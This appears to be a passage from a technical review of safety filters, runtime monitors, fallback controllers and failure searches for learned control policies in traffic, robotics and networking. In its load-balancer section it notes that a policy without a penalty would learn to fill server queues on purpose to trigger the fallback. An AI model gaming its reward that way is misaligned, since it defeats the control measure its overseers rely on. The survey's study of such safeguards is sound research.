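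The weakest result was for merging under high change, where the collision rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. This may be a real failure of the filter or a mistake in the data. The unfiltered collision rates for merging under the three degrees of change are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, and the minimum distances for the same runs are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. Collision rates and distances should not share digits like this, so at least one of the tables probably contains copying errors. Several standard deviations are also larger than the corresponding averages.

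Tomashevskiy compared the filter only with no filter at all. The results therefore support filtering in general but don't show whether the budget has any benefit over a fixed limit.

### A robot's filter on unfamiliar maps

A robot navigation test shows more clearly how a filter can fail when conditions change. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a policy to guide a four-legged robot around stationary obstacles. The test involved no traffic, but the filter uses the same kind of stopping check as the car filters described earlier. Ten times a second, it predicts the robot's path over the next four seconds if the robot began to stop, compares that path with 120 laser distance readings, and changes the command if the robot might not be able to stop safely.

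On the training maps, the robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. Cinun and Hu then ran the robot on three new simulated maps, 500 times each, and on two real courses, 30 times each. The first new map resembled the training maps, the second had narrower passages, and the third had even tighter gaps and obstacles of new sizes and shapes.

The table compares SAFTER with three other filtered systems. The first uses the same safety condition but solves for the action by numerical optimisation. The second checks the robot's current state without predicting a stop, and the third, SEA-Nav, is an earlier navigation system.

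| Map | SAFTER | Same condition, numerical solver | Current state only | SEA-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 99.7% | – | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Low shift | 98.8% | 99.4% | 69.0% | 93.8% |
| Medium shift | 88.6% | 75.0% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| High shift | 61.4% | 67.4% | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Real course 1 | 73.3% | – | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Real course 2 | 76.7% | – | 16.7% | 13.3% |

All the filters were active in these runs. SAFTER's robot never ran out of time on the simulated maps, so every failed run ended with the robot hitting an obstacle or a wall or falling over. This happened in 38.6% of runs on the high-shift map.

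SAFTER's proof applies to a simplified, continuously controlled robot among obstacles its sensor can detect. The real program checks the stopping path only every 0.2 seconds, and the proof does not cover hidden obstacles or errors in how the legs carry out commands. Tight passages probably leave less room for such errors, although Cinun and Hu did not determine which of them caused the failures.

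In another experiment, they kept the filter the same but retrained the policy with a cruder estimate of how the filter alters each action. Success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, and again no run timed out. The drop shows how much the robot's safety depended on the policy, because a filter whose assumptions held would have prevented collisions with either version.

Cinun and Hu also removed the training penalty for needing the filter's corrections, a kind of penalty that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend. The success rate rose to 76.2% on the high-shift map but fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the low-shift map, mostly because the robot ran out of time. A policy that learns to avoid corrections on familiar maps may therefore rely too little on the filter on unfamiliar ones.

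### How much a run of successes can show

Even a filter that never fails in a test may have a substantial failure rate, as the calculation for ten runs on the Athens grid showed. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a more general formula that allows for failures.

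| Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 8 | 43% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 6 | 2.4% |

The second row is for SAFTER on the first real course, and the last row is for the low-shift map. When no trial fails, the bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

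The trials must also be independent. Zhou and colleagues' filters each had no collisions in 2,400 runs, which would give an upper bound of 0.12% on the collision rate. But the 12 controllers shared 200 starting situations. If the controllers tend to succeed or fail in the same situations, the evidence is closer to that from 200 independent trials, which would give a bound of 1.5%.

More trials tighten the bound on the failure rate only for the conditions tested. On the low-shift map, 500 runs would support 95% confidence that SAFTER fails at most 2.4% of the time. On the high-shift map, the same policy and filter failed at 16 times that rate.

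## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback controller

On SAFTER's hardest map, 38.6% of runs failed even though the filter checked the robot's commands throughout. When a policy is that unreliable, engineers may prefer to take control away from it temporarily instead of correcting its actions one by one.

Runtime assurance combines the untrusted policy with a monitor, a fallback controller, and a rule for handing control back. At a junction, for example, the monitor could switch the lights to a fixed-time plan when any queue exceeds 40 cars, and return them to the policy once every queue is below ten. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes this approach as the dominant proposal for letting learned policies control mobile networks safely. It is attractive because engineers need to verify only the fallback and the switching condition,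 which are small and follow fixed rules, rather than the policy, which may be a large neural network.

### Dangerous states and unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check whether the system is close to breaking a constraint, whatever the cause, while others check whether the inputs resemble the training data, even when nothing is going wrong.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can switch to the fallback controller unnecessarily or miss a real problem. The Interstate 24 policy responded quickly to crashes although it had not been trained on any. Such a monitor might have switched control during those crashes to the rule-based algorithm, which responds more slowly. At the junction whose camera can see only 30 queued cars, a monitor that checks single readings raises no alarm when 90 cars are waiting, because the camera still reports 30. To detect the longer queue, the monitor would have to check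 how long the reading had stayed at 30.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) criticises methods that detect unfamiliar inputs for assuming that such inputs are always harmful, when even a very simple neural network can handle some of them. Its monitor instead predicts whether the system will break a safety rule within a set time. The monitor keeps learning while the system is in use and relies on adaptive conformal prediction, so it probably responds slowly to sudden changes, as adaptive margins do.

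### Uncertainty signals for a video policy

Much of the evidence on switching comes from data networks, particularly video streaming. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several qualities. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer. If the network slows and the buffer empties, the picture freezes.

Pensieve, which Hongzi Mao, Ravi Netravali and Mohammad Alizadeh presented in 2017, is a neural network that chooses the quality of each chunk of a streamed video. It learned to do so by reinforcement learning in simulation. The usual score for such a policy is the sum of the chunks' bitrates, minus a penalty μ for each second of freezing, minus the size of each change in bitrate between consecutive chunks. If μ is 4, three chunks at 3, 3 and 1 megabits a second with a half-second freeze score 7 − 2 − 2 = 3. Buffer-based control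 is the simple alternative. It needs no training and picks a higher quality when the buffer is fuller.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a monitor to Pensieve and used buffer-based control as the fallback. They compared three signals of uncertainty:

1. **Unfamiliar readings.** The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten download speeds. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, then judges whether the last five such pairs lie inside it.
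2. **Disagreement between policies.** The researchers trained five policies that differed only in their random starting weights. At each step, the program discards the two outputs furthest from the average and measures how much the other three differ.
3. **Disagreement between value estimates.** The program does the same with five networks that estimate the future reward of a single policy.

The first monitor switched to the fallback controller only after three unfamiliar results in a row, so that one odd reading would not cause a switch. The other two switched when the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for a set number of steps. Lowering the threshold takes control from Pensieve sooner when it is failing, but loses more of its advantage in familiar conditions. Rotman and colleagues tuned both disagreement monitors to match the first monitor's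 score in familiar conditions, so that all three could be compared fairly in unfamiliar ones.

The experiments used six sets of network data: one from a 3G network in Norway, one from a 4G network in Belgium, and four synthetic sets with each download speed drawn independently at random. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve scored highest, buffer-based control lowest, and the monitored versions in between. On the 30 pairs where training and test data came from different sets, Pensieve usually did worse than buffer-based control and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

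All three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores on the mismatched pairs. The monitor for unfamiliar readings had the best worst case and the best average, while the monitor for disagreement between value estimates had the highest single score. The monitor for disagreement between policies had a lower average than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five training runs found different but equally good policies, which would disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold had to be too tolerant. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds that the usual measures of disagreement do not correspond to any definite probability that conditions are unfamiliar.

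The simplest monitor was also the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra policy and four for each value network. But the test may overstate how well all three monitors work, because only two of the 30 mismatched pairs involve two real networks. Each of the others includes at least one synthetic dataset whose speeds jump at random from step to step, a much starker change than moving from one mobile network to another.

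### Pensieve with real viewers

Rotman and colleagues replayed recorded and synthetic network speeds in an emulator, while Yan, Ayers and colleagues tested Pensieve on the public internet in *Learning in situ* (2020). They built Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assigned each visit to one of five algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing.

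| Algorithm | Time frozen | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu (planning with a learned predictor) | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| Planning with a simple predictor | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Cautious planning with a simple predictor | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve's picture quality, measured by how closely the compressed picture resembles the original, was 0.30 dB lower than that of buffer-based control. Its video was frozen for slightly less of the time, but the difference is within the margin of error. Only 4% of streams froze at all, so a few bad connections can decide an average. With at least two and a half years of viewing per algorithm, the 95% intervals on the share of time frozen were still between ±13% and ±21% of the value. Even the narrowest of these would put Pensieve between 0.148% and 0.192%, a range that includes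 buffer-based control's 0.19%.

Earlier studies claimed gains of 12% to 25% for Pensieve, based on recorded speeds or on real-world tests lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of viewing per algorithm would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% reduction in freezing. If the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, narrowing it from ±17% to ±5% would take about 29 years per algorithm.

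The comparison was not entirely fair to Pensieve, which was built to maximise bitrate. The researchers could not change it to maximise the quality measure they used, while the other four algorithms received the quality of every available chunk. This may explain Pensieve's lower picture quality. A similar policy did slightly better at Facebook, where it raised bitrate by 1.6%, but its effect on freezing over 30 million streams was too small to distinguish from noise.

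Fugu gives clearer evidence that the simulator was at fault. It uses a neural network only to predict how long a chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planner chooses the video quality. The preprint *Learning in situ* (2019) compares a version trained on Puffer's data with one trained in an emulator. With real viewers, the emulator-trained version did far worse than every other algorithm. In the emulator, Pensieve's video had frozen less than that of any other algorithm tested.

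Training on more realistic recorded speeds may not be enough. The team retrained one of the existing algorithms on speeds recorded at Puffer and got similar results. A recording contains the speeds that occurred but not how the network would have responded to other choices, so an algorithm trained on replayed recordings can still meet a network that responds differently in use.

Conditions on Puffer changed little once the training data were representative. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) compares a version of Fugu retrained every day with one left unchanged since February 2019. Over almost three years, daily retraining improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced the time video spent stalled by 4.17%. Pensieve's difficulty on Puffer was therefore probably present from the first day. The trial had no monitor for unfamiliar conditions, but one might have detected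 them most of the time, and the combined system would then have relied mostly on buffer-based control.

### A load balancer that learns in service

A policy that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to new conditions, but it has to make mistakes to learn. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) limit the damage with a fallback, which they compare to training wheels on a bicycle.

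The simulated load balancer sends each incoming request to one of ten servers of different speeds. If that server takes too long to respond, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to a second server. The policy chooses both servers and how long to wait. Copies save time when the servers are lightly loaded, but they add to the queues when load rises, so a policy trained under light load can overwhelm the system.

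The monitor detects a dangerous state when any server has 100 or more requests in its queue. The fallback then sends every new request to the shortest queue, without copies, until all the queues are empty. The policy loses reward while the fallback is active. Without that penalty, it would learn to fill the queues to trigger the fallback, which earns more reward than the policy early in training.

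The researchers suddenly changed the workload three times, first increasing the share of small requests, then doubling the request rate, then shuffling the server speeds. Each time, the policy soon pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. No queue reached 300, and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds while the policy adapted. After adapting, its average response time was 9.8% shorter than that of the best fixed rule under the first workload and 11.5% shorter under the third. In a separate run without the fallback, queues grew without limit early in training.

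Mao and colleagues also prove that the policy can still reach the optimum with the fallback in place, provided that the best policy never enters an unsafe state. Strictly, their load balancer does not meet this condition. Requests arrive at random, so 1,000 could arrive almost at once, and at least one of the ten queues would then reach 100 under any policy. This is so unlikely that it hardly matters in practice.

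The number of decisions needed is a bigger obstacle on roads. The program must make 500,000 decisions without the fallback before it treats the policy as settled and a new burst of alarms as a sign of changed conditions. A junction that decides every ten seconds would take 58 days to make that many.

### How many switches are needed

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose that 1% of periods are unfamiliar and that the monitor detects 95% of them, but also raises an alarm in 5% of familiar periods. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. If each alarm triggers a switch to the fallback controller, only 95 of the 590 switches, or 16%, are needed.

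| False alarms in familiar periods | Needed switches if 1% of periods are unfamiliar | Needed switches if 10% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 68% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

The true figure may be even lower, because a policy can handle some unfamiliar conditions. If it handles half of those the monitor detects, only 8% of the switches in the first case help.

The monitor can still be worth having when only a low share of its switches are needed. In the first case there are 5.2 needless switches for every needed one, so switching is worthwhile if the benefit of a needed switch is more than 5.2 times the harm of a needless one. The monitor meets that condition if the fixed-time plan adds five seconds of delay per car in ordinary traffic and saves 60 in unfamiliar traffic. But staff who see five false alarms for every real one may learn to ignore the monitor or turn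 it off.

Successive results from Rotman and colleagues' monitor are far from independent. Each result draws on the last 14 download speeds, and the next uses 13 of the same ones, so a single odd reading can cause several alarms in a row. Waiting for three alarms in a row is therefore likely to prevent fewer false alarms than it would if the results were independent. With independent results, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about one in 8,000, and the monitor would still catch 86% of unfamiliar periods.

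Some later work chooses the threshold by the share of failures it would miss. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a policy that runs an electricity network. It judges which states in held-out data are critical by how far the policy falls short of a reference policy, then sets the threshold so that the fallback covers all but a chosen fraction of those states. This limits misses but not false alarms, and the limit applies only to states like those in the held-out data.

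### Switching too late or too often

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the switch to the fallback. Suppose the monitor takes an hour to react at the junction where the queue grows by 90 cars an hour. A fallback that gives the approach green half the time would only stop the queue from growing. One that gives it green 55% of the time would clear the queue, but only after another hour. If the monitor had reacted after 20 minutes, this second fallback would have cleared the queue in another 20 minutes.

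If a car switches too late, its fallback controller can be unable to prevent a collision. A common design simulates a few seconds of driving under the policy and switches if the simulation ends in a collision. If a car approaches a stationary lorry at 30 m/s and the policy holds its speed, a three-second simulation reveals the collision only when the lorry is 90 metres away, but a fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 metres to stop.

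*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a monitor can miss a failure that is already unavoidable, and that looking further ahead does not fix this in general, because the system can take longer than the lookahead to reach the failure. The monitor should instead use a recoverable set, which is a set of states from which the fallback controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor lets the learned policy act only if the next state is also in the set.

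This rule can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the fallback can only brake in its own lane, while the policy is steering into an empty lane to pass the lorry. At 100 metres, the car is outside the recoverable set because the fallback would hit the lorry, but the policy would pass it safely.

The rule for returning control to the policy can cause frequent switching. If control returned as soon as a queue fell from 100 to 99, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. Mao and colleagues avoid this by waiting until every queue is empty. But if the policy is frozen, waiting only slows the cycle. At the junction, the policy's queue reaches 100 after 67 minutes. A fallback with 55% green takes another 67 minutes to clear it, and then the policy starts again. In the load balancer, the cycle ends because the policy learns from each failure.

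Returning control only when conditions look familiar again would stop the cycle, but the fallback can change the measurements used to judge familiarity. In video streaming, measured download speed depends partly on chunk size. If buffer-based control requests different chunk sizes than Pensieve would, a monitor of download speeds may get unfamiliar readings even when the network hasn't changed. Rotman and colleagues describe no rule for returning to Pensieve.

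### Optimal switching

Miller and colleagues treat switching as an optimisation problem. At each step, the switching rule selects either the untrusted controller or the fallback, and the aim is to maximise total reward without ever entering an unsafe state. The reward could be one point for every step under the untrusted controller, or for every step in a desired position.

They turn the safety rule into a penalty so large that no reward can make up for it. If the largest reward in one step is R and the discount factor is γ, the total reward can never exceed R/(1 − γ). In a system with n states, a fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, so discounting shrinks the penalty by less than a factor of γⁿ. The penalty is therefore

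R / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

If the best rule under this penalty has a total of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule collects more reward.

The penalty becomes enormous in a large system. With R = 1, γ = 0.995 and 10,000 states, it is about 10²⁴. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n, the number of states, with the length of a run. For cruise control, this was 150 steps, which gives a penalty of about 424. That is enough to rule out a collision within 150 steps, but not a later one. The proof also applies only to the best rule, which training a neural network may not find.

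In the cruise-control test, one car followed another that drove at a constant speed. The untrusted controller always accelerated or braked as hard as possible, while the fallback adjusted its speed smoothly. The learned rule had trained on one of the three combinations of starting position and speed in the table.

| Switching rule | Time under the untrusted controller | Runs that broke the safety rule |
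|---|---|---|
| Simulate ahead | 66–70% | 2 of 3 |
| Calculate all reachable states | 12–19% | 1 of 3 |
| Learned | 54–72% | 0 of 3 |

For cruise control, Miller and colleagues used a recoverable set, which should have prevented the violation in the second row, but the car may have started outside the set. In a further 100 random scenarios, neither this rule nor the learned one failed, but a failure rate of up to 3% could still produce that result. The calculation of reachable states allowed the untrusted controller more time than the learned rule did when there was an obstacle in the path or four aircraft were following.

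The choice of reward also affects how often the learned rule uses the untrusted controller. The rule used it 5.6% of the time when rewarded for keeping a good position and 65.3% of the time when rewarded for using it. The average distance to the car ahead was almost the same, at 11.6 and 12.3 respectively. Using an untrusted controller more often is therefore a poor goal unless it is better than the fallback.

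A learned switching rule also makes runtime assurance much less appealing, because the switching condition is a neural network with over 500,000 parameters. Engineers would have to verify that network or back it up with a simpler check.

### Whether the fallback copes

A switch helps only if the fallback does better than the policy in the new conditions. At the simulated Kuwaiti junction, 15% more traffic might well have triggered a monitor, and switching to the fixed-time plan would have raised the average delay from 29 to 52 seconds. But on the least familiar demand pattern at the invented four-way junction, actuated control had shorter eastbound delays than the policy trained on one pattern, so a switch would have helped. Engineers need to test the fallback under the same changes as the policy.

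The suitable fallback depends on the kind of shift. A fixed-time plan ignores the detectors, so it still works when they fail, but it can't respond to a surge in demand. Actuated control can respond to the surge but needs working detectors. In the load balancer, sending requests to the shortest queue empties the queues only while the servers together can handle the load. Mao and colleagues say that self-driving vehicles have no guaranteed safe fallback.

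Vehicles can use a fallback that relies on fewer assumptions. When the monitor in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* detects unusual behaviour by a pedestrian, the planner stops using the predicted path and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach. The planner must still assume a maximum pedestrian speed, and in a crowd this approach may leave the vehicle nowhere to go.

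Other systems generate a fallback when they need one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to generate fallback plans for mobile robots and accepts a plan if it stays away from known failures. This approach could handle situations that no engineer had prepared for, but nobody can verify the plan in advance, and a new situation may involve a failure that is not yet known.

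*Streetwise Agents* (Soni, Das and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the policy's output in unfamiliar conditions instead of switching to a fallback controller. The policy estimates the available bandwidth during video calls. A second neural network is trained to reproduce familiar readings, and its error on the current readings measures how unfamiliar they are. The program then shifts the policy's estimate in the direction that the learned value function rates as better. In emulated calls on networks that lose data, this improved results by about 15% over the unadjusted policy, and on stable networks it did no worse. But the value function learned from the same limited data as the policy, so in very unfamiliar conditions it could shift the estimate the wrong way, with no trusted controller to take over.

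## Searching for failures and turning them into runtime rules

A monitor for unfamiliar conditions reacts to unusual inputs even when the policy handles them well. Engineers can instead look for the policy's mistakes before deployment and add rules that correct only those. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that automates both steps.

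REGUARD was tested on three policies for data networks. Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, Sage limits how much data a sender may have in transit (congestion control), and Park assigns incoming jobs to ten servers. All three optimize performance, so a failure reduces speed or picture quality, and REGUARD does not enforce a hard safety rule.

### Low reward and high regret

Searching a simulator for conditions in which the policy scores badly tends to turn up conditions in which every controller does badly, such as a link that loses most of its packets. These failures reveal little about the policy, because no other choice would have helped.

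Hè and colleagues search for regret instead:

R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e)

Here e is a scenario, a sequence of network conditions such as a link's capacity in each interval. J is the expected total reward in that scenario, π is the learned policy, and π* is the best alternative for the same scenario.

In this invented example, the score is the percentage of a link's capacity that the sender manages to use.

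| Scenario | Learned policy | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link loses half of all packets | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Capacity drops for a second, then returns | 30 | 85 | 55 | 55 |

A search for low reward returns the first scenario, where no controller works well, while a search for high regret returns the second, where the policy wastes capacity that algorithm A would have used. The reference should be the best of several algorithms because, measured against algorithm B alone, the second scenario's regret would be only 25, and the search might return a less serious mistake instead.

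The bandit that chose traffic for the Athens grid was scored on the total time vehicles spent waiting, so it searched for low reward. It may have favoured some mixes that would congest the grid under any signal timing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) tackles a similar problem in training that deliberately disturbs the policy. The method limits each disturbance so that the worst-case return plus a chosen share of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns stays achievable. If the normal return is 100, the worst is 20 and the share is one half, a return of 60 must remain achievable.

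### The two-level search

The outer level of REGUARD's search is itself a reinforcement-learning program. At each step it observes the state of the system under the policy, sets the next network condition, and receives the regret as its reward. The operator limits the conditions it can set, for example by specifying a range for the link's capacity. The inner level finds the best alternative for each scenario the outer level produces.

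Trying every possible alternative would take too long, so the inner level searches only a limited set. For Sage, it chooses among three standard congestion-control algorithms: Cubic, BBR and NewReno. For Park, it chooses among three simple standard rules, which send each job to the server that would finish it soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one. For Pensieve, it tries every sequence of video qualities for the next few chunks. With six qualities, five chunks give 7,776 sequences, while a full video of 48 chunks has about 2 × 10³⁷.

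The comparison is fair only if every algorithm faces the same conditions. Sage runs in emulation, where real congestion-control software sends packets over an artificial link. Hè and colleagues start a separate copy of the link for each algorithm, change all the copies at the same time, and stop a test early if the copies diverge. For Park, every alternative starts from the same snapshot of the queues.

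All of these references benefit from hindsight. An operator would have to choose between Cubic, BBR and NewReno before knowing the conditions, whereas the search selects whichever performed best afterwards. Pensieve's reference has a bigger advantage, because it uses the download speeds of chunks that the player has not yet requested. Some of the regret therefore comes from not knowing the future, which no controller can avoid.

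### What the theorem certifies

Any scenario that the search returns shows that the worst regret within the operator's limits is at least that large. Hè and colleagues' theorem adds how much larger it could be:

R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ

The outer search finds a regret within ε of the highest it could have measured. In the worst scenario, the reference it uses is within δ of the best one in its class. If the search finds a regret of 55, with ε = 5 and δ = 10, the worst regret is at most 55 + 5 + 10 = 70.

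The proof has three steps. A weaker reference can only lower the measured regret, so the scenario found has a true regret at least as large as its measured regret. That measured regret is at most ε below the measured regret of the truly worst scenario. The worst scenario's measured regret is at most δ below its true regret.

The theorem takes ε and δ as given, and Hè and colleagues do not claim that a particular training algorithm always achieves a small ε. The meaning of δ also depends on the class of references. If the class contains only three algorithms and the search picks the best of them, δ is zero by definition, even though a fourth might reveal a larger loss. The lower bound still holds in that case, but the upper limit of 70 applies only to losses relative to those three algorithms.

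The theorem does not guarantee that a protected controller is safe in scenarios nobody searched. If a new search against that controller finds a regret of only 4, the worst regret is at least 4, but without a known ε it could still be 60.

### The mistakes the search found

The table compares average losses in the scenarios REGUARD found, in those the next-best search method found, and in normal traffic. For Sage and Park, it gives the share of achievable performance that the policy lost. Pensieve's losses vary so widely that Hè and colleagues report their logarithm.

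| Policy | REGUARD | Next-best search | Normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| Park | 43.5% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (logarithm) | 4.84 | 4.00 | 1.09 |

The losses of 43–64% in the paper's abstract are therefore for Sage and Park. According to the results section, REGUARD found gaps about 7 times as large as those the next-best method found for Pensieve, 1.6 times as large for Sage and 6.2 times as large for Park. For Pensieve and Sage, the next-best method was random testing, which beat three purpose-built methods. This is weak evidence against those methods in general, since at least one of them, Genet, looks for scenarios that are useful for training.

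In one scenario, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. A 50-second run shows how such losses can arise. When the link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 megabits a second, Sage cut its window, the amount of data it allows in transit, from 261 packets to 11. It then took 9.15 seconds to regain half its earlier window. BBR also cut back, but regained half in 50 milliseconds. After the longest low-capacity spell, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds of capacity returning, while Sage needed 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

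BBR's response also had a drawback. In the first second after the drop, its window averaged 1,097 packets, and a 5-megabit-per-second link needs about 2.6 seconds to deliver that many. If the network stores them all, a video call on the same link would have a long delay. The reward in these tests gives throughput a weight of 0.60, delay 0.25 and loss 0.15. With more weight on delay, Sage's more cautious sending might seem less like a mistake.

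Park's failure is easier to judge. In one stretch dominated by small jobs, Park sent 97.3% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, while the rule that picks the server that would finish soonest sent 81.1% of them to fast ones. Across all the scenarios REGUARD found for Park, at least one fast server was idle at 98.0% of decisions, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the losses.

Pensieve's worst choice was a bitrate of 4,300 kilobits a second on a link that carried one kilobit a second, where the reference chose 300. A four-second chunk encoded at Pensieve's bitrate takes 4.8 hours to download, compared with 20 minutes at the reference's. With a penalty of 4.3 points for each second of freezing, the scores differ by about 68,800 points. The base-10 logarithm of that difference is 4.84, the same as the average gap in the table.

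If the penalty for freezing has no ceiling, a search for high regret can also end in hopeless conditions, such as a 20-minute wait for four seconds of video, which no viewer would tolerate. An operator could prevent this by setting a higher minimum capacity or capping the penalty, which would direct the search towards mistakes that viewers would notice.

### From a failed scenario to a rule

REGUARD turns the scenarios into runtime rules in five steps.

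1. **Mark the risky states.** The program marks states from scenarios with high regret. The published criterion uses the regret of the whole scenario, so it can also mark good decisions in a bad run.
2. **Label the correction.** At each state, the program compares the policy's action with the reference's. The label is "back off" if the policy was too aggressive and "push harder" if it was too cautious. If the reference was not reliably better or the direction is unclear, the label is "abstain".
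3. **Learn threshold rules.** A rule-learning program called NetNomos looks for combinations of conditions that predict each label. The thresholds are percentiles from normal traffic, such as a delay longer than 95% of normal delays.
4. **Adjust the action.** In service, the filter checks the rules against the current state. If none matches, it abstains and the policy's action passes unchanged.
5. **Search again.** The outer search looks for failures of the protected controller. NetNomos then learns a new set of rules from all the examples so far, which avoids contradictions between old rules and later patches.

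The rules are short enough for an engineer to read. The table gives one rule for each policy. "Low" and "high" are relative to normal traffic.

| Policy | Conditions | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Packet loss has just jumped, but delay is low and little data is arriving | Push harder |
| Pensieve | Little video stored, low download speed, long download delay, large next chunk | Choose less than 750 kilobits a second |
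| Park | Server 1 is busier than the lightest server, server 9 is not, and total load is low | Allow server 9 |

Sage's filter corrects an action by moving it up or down by a small fixed step. Pensieve's filter sets a range of permitted bitrates and, if the policy chooses one outside that range, substitutes the permitted bitrate that the policy rated highest. Park's filter does the same with a list of permitted servers.

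A fixed step limits the damage a wrong rule can do to one decision. But Sage acts every 10 milliseconds, so a rule that keeps matching can push Sage's action in the same direction 100 times a second. Park's rules depend on which server is fast. If an operator shuffled the server speeds, as Mao and colleagues did in their load-balancer test, the rule in the table might send jobs to a slow server. The percentiles also go out of date when normal traffic changes.

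### How much of the loss the rules recover

Hè and colleagues learned the rules from training scenarios and tested them on held-out ones. In the first round, the rules removed 79–85% of the gap on REGUARD's own kind of scenario.

| Test scenarios | Pensieve | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by REGUARD | 85% | 80% | 79% |
| Found by two other methods | 75% and 22% | 99% and 90% | 68% and 36% |
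| Normal traffic | 19% | 33% | 36% |

The second row is the best evidence that the rules correct recurring mistakes, because those scenarios were not used to produce the rules. The results vary a lot, though, and every scenario came from the same simulators or emulator as the training data. The gains on normal traffic are small in absolute terms. Sage was already within 1.7% of its reference there, so closing a third of that gap is an improvement of little more than half a percentage point.

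With the same rule learner, rules learned from more damaging scenarios gave more protection on average than rules learned from milder ones. This supports the effort put into searching for severe failures.

Later rounds reduced the losses further. Each row below gives the average gap that a new search found after the previous round's rules were in place. Park's starting value is ten percentage points lower here than in the earlier comparison.

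| Search | Pensieve (logarithm) | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without rules | 4.84 | 63.8% | 33.5% |
| Second | 1.93 | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| Third | 1.22 | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Fourth | 1.24 | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The roughly 75% improvement that Hè and colleagues report for Pensieve is the fall in the logarithm of the gap. The gap itself shrank by a factor of about 4,000. Most of the improvement came early, and by the fourth search the remaining losses were close to those in normal traffic. Either few serious failures remained or this kind of search could no longer find them. Running a different search method against the protected controller would help show which.

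The filter is fast enough on average. The policy and filter together used 11–32% of the time available for a decision in Pensieve, 48–50% in Sage and 2–7% in Park. Sage's policy used 41% without the filter. These averages don't rule out an occasional late decision, which matters most for Sage because its limit is 10 milliseconds.

Hè and colleagues tested Sage in emulation, and Pensieve and Park in simulation, so none of this evidence comes from a network in public use. Pensieve's record on Puffer suggests that good results in an emulator may not carry over to real viewers. Finding a worst case also doesn't show how often it occurs. If a scenario that reduces performance by 64% affects one session in 10,000, it lowers the average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

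The tests also could not measure fairness between flows, meaning how evenly senders share a link, because each congestion controller had its own copy of the link. In these tests, a rule that makes Sage send more aggressively recovers unused capacity. On a shared link, the same rule might take capacity from other senders, and the reward would increase in either case.

### Retraining the policy instead

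Engineers could also fine-tune the policy, or train it further, on the discovered scenarios. Hè and colleagues tried this with Sage on a set that included the scenario where it fell 94% behind BBR. Sage's throughput in that scenario rose but stayed below the achievable level, and its throughput fell on a benchmark where it had previously done well. Across their retraining tests, the gap on normal traffic grew by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and to roughly 15 times its original size for Sage.

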